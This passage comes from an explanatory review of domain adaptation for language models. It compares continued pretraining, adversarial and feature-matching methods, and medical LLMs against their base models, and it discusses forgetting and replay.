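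Neither adaptation reduced accuracy on the source. Fine-tuning on target labels did, from 98.2% to 92.4% on modern English.

### Adding a domain-adversarial loss

The most direct comparison with feature matching is *UDALM* (Karouzos, Paraskevopoulos and Potamianos, 2021), which used Amazon reviews of books, DVDs, electronics and kitchen appliances. *UDALM* trained BERT to classify reviews as positive or negative, using labeled reviews from one product category and up to 20,000 unlabeled reviews from another. It tested all 12 pairs of categories and ran each experiment five times.

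Their own method, also called UDALM, keeps predicting words during fine-tuning so that the network doesn't drift back toward the source. After continued pretraining on the target, it minimizes

$$L = \lambda\,L_{\text{class}}(\text{source}) + (1-\lambda)\,L_{\text{words}}(\text{target}), \qquad \lambda = \frac{n}{n+m}$$

where n and m are the numbers of source and target reviews in a batch. With 4 source and 32 target reviews, the classification loss has a weight of one ninth.

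| Method | Average target accuracy | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Source-only BERT | 89.93% | 0.65 |
| Continued pretraining | 90.78% | 0.67 |
| Continued pretraining, then adversarial training | 87.68% | 1.53 |
| UDALM | 91.74% | 0.38 |

UDALM gained 1.8 points, removing about 18% of the source-only model's errors. Adversarial training, which as in DANN trains the network to hide a review's domain, scored 3.1 points below the pretrained network it started from. Its results also varied more than twice as much. Karouzos and colleagues tried several weights for the adversarial method's domain loss and reported the best, but did little tuning for the other methods, so a lack of tuning doesn't explain the poor result.

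One problem they observed was that the network can increase the domain loss without making source and target features harder to separate. It can do this by making source reviews look like target reviews to the domain head and vice versa, so that every domain prediction is wrong. A domain head that keeps learning can correct for the swap, which makes the outcome sensitive to the balance between the losses.

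Bringing the two domains' features closer together did not necessarily make predictions more accurate. Adversarial training and continued pretraining reduced the measured distance between domains by similar amounts, but their accuracy differed by 3 points. UDALM had the highest accuracy even though its distance was not much smaller than the source-only model's.

Other adversarial methods have done better. *Knowledge Distillation for BERT Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Ryu and Lee, 2020) combines adversarial training with distillation, in which one model learns to reproduce another's predictions, and reports the best results to date on 30 pairs of sentiment domains. Karouzos and colleagues list an average of 90.12% on their own 12 pairs for BERT-DAAT, another adversarial method. This is barely above their source-only model, and the two numbers come from different code. The evidence against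 a plain adversarial loss on BERT therefore doesn't extend to every method that includes one.

Uppaal, Li and Hu (2024), in *How Useful is Continued Pre-Training for Generative Unsupervised Domain Adaptation?*, made a similar comparison with T5, a model that writes its answer as text. They used source labels and 40 pairs of domains. Half the pairs were Amazon product categories. The other half were genres such as fiction and government reports, where the model had to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Their feature-matching method, UDAPTER, applies MMD in every layer.

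| Task | UDAPTER | Continued pretraining | Source and target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 89.02% (2.17) | 89.34% (0.48) | 92.66% (0.45) |
| Relation between sentences | 70.19% (1.71) | 74.12% (0.68) | 78.14% (0.25) |

The numbers in brackets are standard deviations over three runs. The methods tied on reviews, but continued pretraining was 3.9 points better on sentence pairs. Its results also varied less between runs on both.

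This table has no source-only model, so it can't show whether either method beats standard training. Uppaal and colleagues ran a closer test on one pair, with clothing reviews as the source and film reviews as the target. They gave T5 the same two stages of training but varied the text in the first. Target accuracy was 76.5% with source text alone and 83.3% with source and target text, while source accuracy hardly changed. The 6.8-point difference must come from the film reviews, though a single pair doesn't establish a typical gain.

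### What predicting words can teach

Suppose the labeled reviews are of books and the target reviews are of kitchen appliances. No book review calls a product leaky, so the labels provide no direct information about that word. In the unlabeled appliance reviews, "leaky" often appears near "disappointed" and "returned". To predict the hidden word in "the kettle was leaky and I was very ___", the network has to connect "leaky" with disappointment. A classifier that has learned from book reviews that disappointment is negative can then classify the kettle review as negative.

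Uppaal and colleagues propose that hidden words are often informative about the label, so a model that learns to predict them implicitly learns part of the task.

Continued pretraining also doesn't force source and target features to match, so it avoids the errors that feature matching causes when class proportions differ. Such errors could have contributed to adversarial training's failure on the Amazon reviews. The labeled reviews in each category were half positive and half negative, but the unlabeled ones were a random sample, and customers usually write more positive reviews than negative ones. Karouzos and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and the swapped domain predictions are another possible cause.

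If the benefit comes from new words and usage, it should disappear when the target text contains little that is new. News topic classification fits this prediction. RoBERTa had already been trained on news, and training it on another 11.9 million articles slightly worsened its prediction of hidden words in news (the loss rose from 1.08 to 1.16) and left its classification score at 93.9. The toxic comment task in WILDS also fits, since its unlabeled comments came from the same collection as the labeled ones.

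Karouzos and colleagues found that continued pretraining helped slightly on Amazon reviews when the products changed, but Sagawa and colleagues found no gain when the reviewers changed. This may be because new products bring new words, while new reviewers differ mainly in how they award stars. The two studies also used different language models and rating scales, so the comparison is only suggestive.

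Continued pretraining on domain text can add little even when the domain's vocabulary is new to the model, because labeled target examples can also teach that vocabulary. On the sentences from biomedical abstracts, it added 3.2 points when the model had 500 labels but only 0.4 when it had 18,040. Some of the news and review tasks have both familiar text and many labels, so it is hard to tell which explains their smaller gains.

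In the Amazon experiments, pretraining on electronics reviews raised accuracy on electronics by 2.3 points when the labels came from DVD reviews, but not at all when they came from book reviews. The new vocabulary was the same in both cases, so it doesn't easily explain the difference. Results varied by more than a point between runs, so chance may account for part of it.

### Medical language models and their base models

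Developers have applied continued pretraining to much larger models, especially in medicine. They typically take an open model such as Llama, train it further on biomedical papers, and report better results on medical exam questions. Many of these reports compare the new model with unrelated models or use a prompt chosen only for the new model.

In *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Mani and colleagues (2024) compared ten medical language models with the models they came from. They used validation questions to choose, separately for each model, the best of 11 prompt formats and, where the prompt included solved examples, the best of 10 sets of examples. They counted a medical model as better or worse only if a 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy excluded zero.

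Most of these tests don't use labels from a separate source domain. The models answered with no solved examples, with three from the target task, or after fine-tuning on that task's training set. The table shows how often the medical model was better than, tied with or worse than its base model. The results for exam questions cover seven models, because the other three had already been trained on those datasets.

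| Test | Better | Tied | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, no examples | 9.0% | 56.2% | 34.8% |
| Exam questions, three examples | 12.4% | 49.4% | 38.2% |
| Clinical notes, no examples | 28.0% | 36.0% | 36.0% |
| Clinical notes, three examples | 26.7% | 16.7% | 56.7% |
| Exam questions, after fine-tuning | 53.8% | 46.2% | 0% |
| Clinical notes, after fine-tuning | 6.7% | 90.7% | 2.7% |

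Without fine-tuning, the medical models were worse more often than better in all four tests. Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) reported almost the same pattern on exam questions in the shorter *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*. With fine-tuning, the medical models were consistently better on exam questions, but by an average of only 1.6 points of accuracy. On clinical notes, which are closer to a hospital's daily work, nearly every comparison was a tie.

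The method of comparison can reverse the conclusion. When Jeong and colleagues chose the prompt only for the medical model and counted any difference as a win, its share of wins on exam questions asked without examples rose from 9.0% to 74.2%. The two prompts could differ by as little as the symbols around the word "Question". Choosing the prompt for only one model creates the same problem as an undertuned baseline in image adaptation.

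Some of the losses reflect answer format more than medical knowledge. When the researchers restricted each model to the letters of the answer options, the share of losses on exam questions with no examples in the prompt fell from 34.8% to 14.6%. Wins rose to 16.9%, and the rest were ties. Some gains have a similar cause. Clinical-Camel, a medical version of Llama 2, beat its base model on 87.5% of the clinical-note datasets when the prompt had no examples, but on none when it had three. The base model had not been trained to follow instructions, so the examples may have shown it the format that the medical version had already learned.

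These results cover particular public models from 2023 and 2024, several of which were trained on conversations or exam questions with answers as well as on plain text. The results don't rule out teaching a model medicine through continued pretraining. A likely reason for the small effect is that the base models had already been trained on much of the same material, since biomedical papers are widely available online.

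### Style, knowledge and forgetting

Specialized text in other languages may contain more that models have not already learned. In *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?*, Doll, Schulze Buschhoff and colleagues (2026) trained eight Qwen models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on up to 9.5 billion tokens of German medical text. The models could already follow instructions, and the researchers merged each adapted model's weights with those of the original to preserve that ability.

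They followed two measures through 18 stages of training: accuracy on multiple-choice medical questions, and how often GPT-5-mini, acting as a judge, preferred the adapted model's free-text answers to the original's. The preference score reached 90% of its total gain after a median of 1.7 billion tokens, compared with 3.5 billion for multiple-choice accuracy. With so few models, this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.06).

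The judge's scores suggest that helpfulness, clarity and engagement peaked early, while factual accuracy kept improving until the end. On a German version of HealthBench, which grades health conversations against criteria written by physicians, only two of the eight models ended up scoring higher than their original versions. A developer who relied on an AI judge's preferences could therefore stop training too early, or approve a model that mainly sounds more like a doctor.

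Doll and colleagues also cite an earlier study with more favorable results, in which Qwen models specialized in Portuguese law, medicine and accounting outperformed general ones at every size with the same computing budget. That study measured how well the models predicted the answers to multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't show whether their free-text answers improved.

A general-purpose model that improves in one field may get worse at others. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) examined versions of Qwen2.5 specialized in programming and mathematics. It found little to moderate forgetting of general knowledge, with less in larger models and more in the mathematics models than in the programming ones. Gains in the specialty rarely carried over to other tasks.

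Plain next-word training also suits instruction-following models poorly, because ordinary documents aren't written as requests and answers. *IKnow* (2025) rewrote the prediction tasks as instructions, which beat plain next-word training in 19 of 24 comparisons. The gains over the unadapted model were sometimes tiny. On one set of science questions, a Llama model with 3 billion parameters scored 39.5 before adaptation, 39.4 after plain training and 39.7 after training on one version of the instruction tasks.

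Another remedy is replay, which mixes general text into the specialized text. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites work by Kotha and Liang in which replay both prevented forgetting and improved results on the target task. In the paper's own experiments, including the specialized text in the original pretraining gave better results than adding it later, whatever the amount of replay. The advantage was largest for fields rare in the general text. Few developers can use this finding directly, because most start from a model that someone else has already pretrained.
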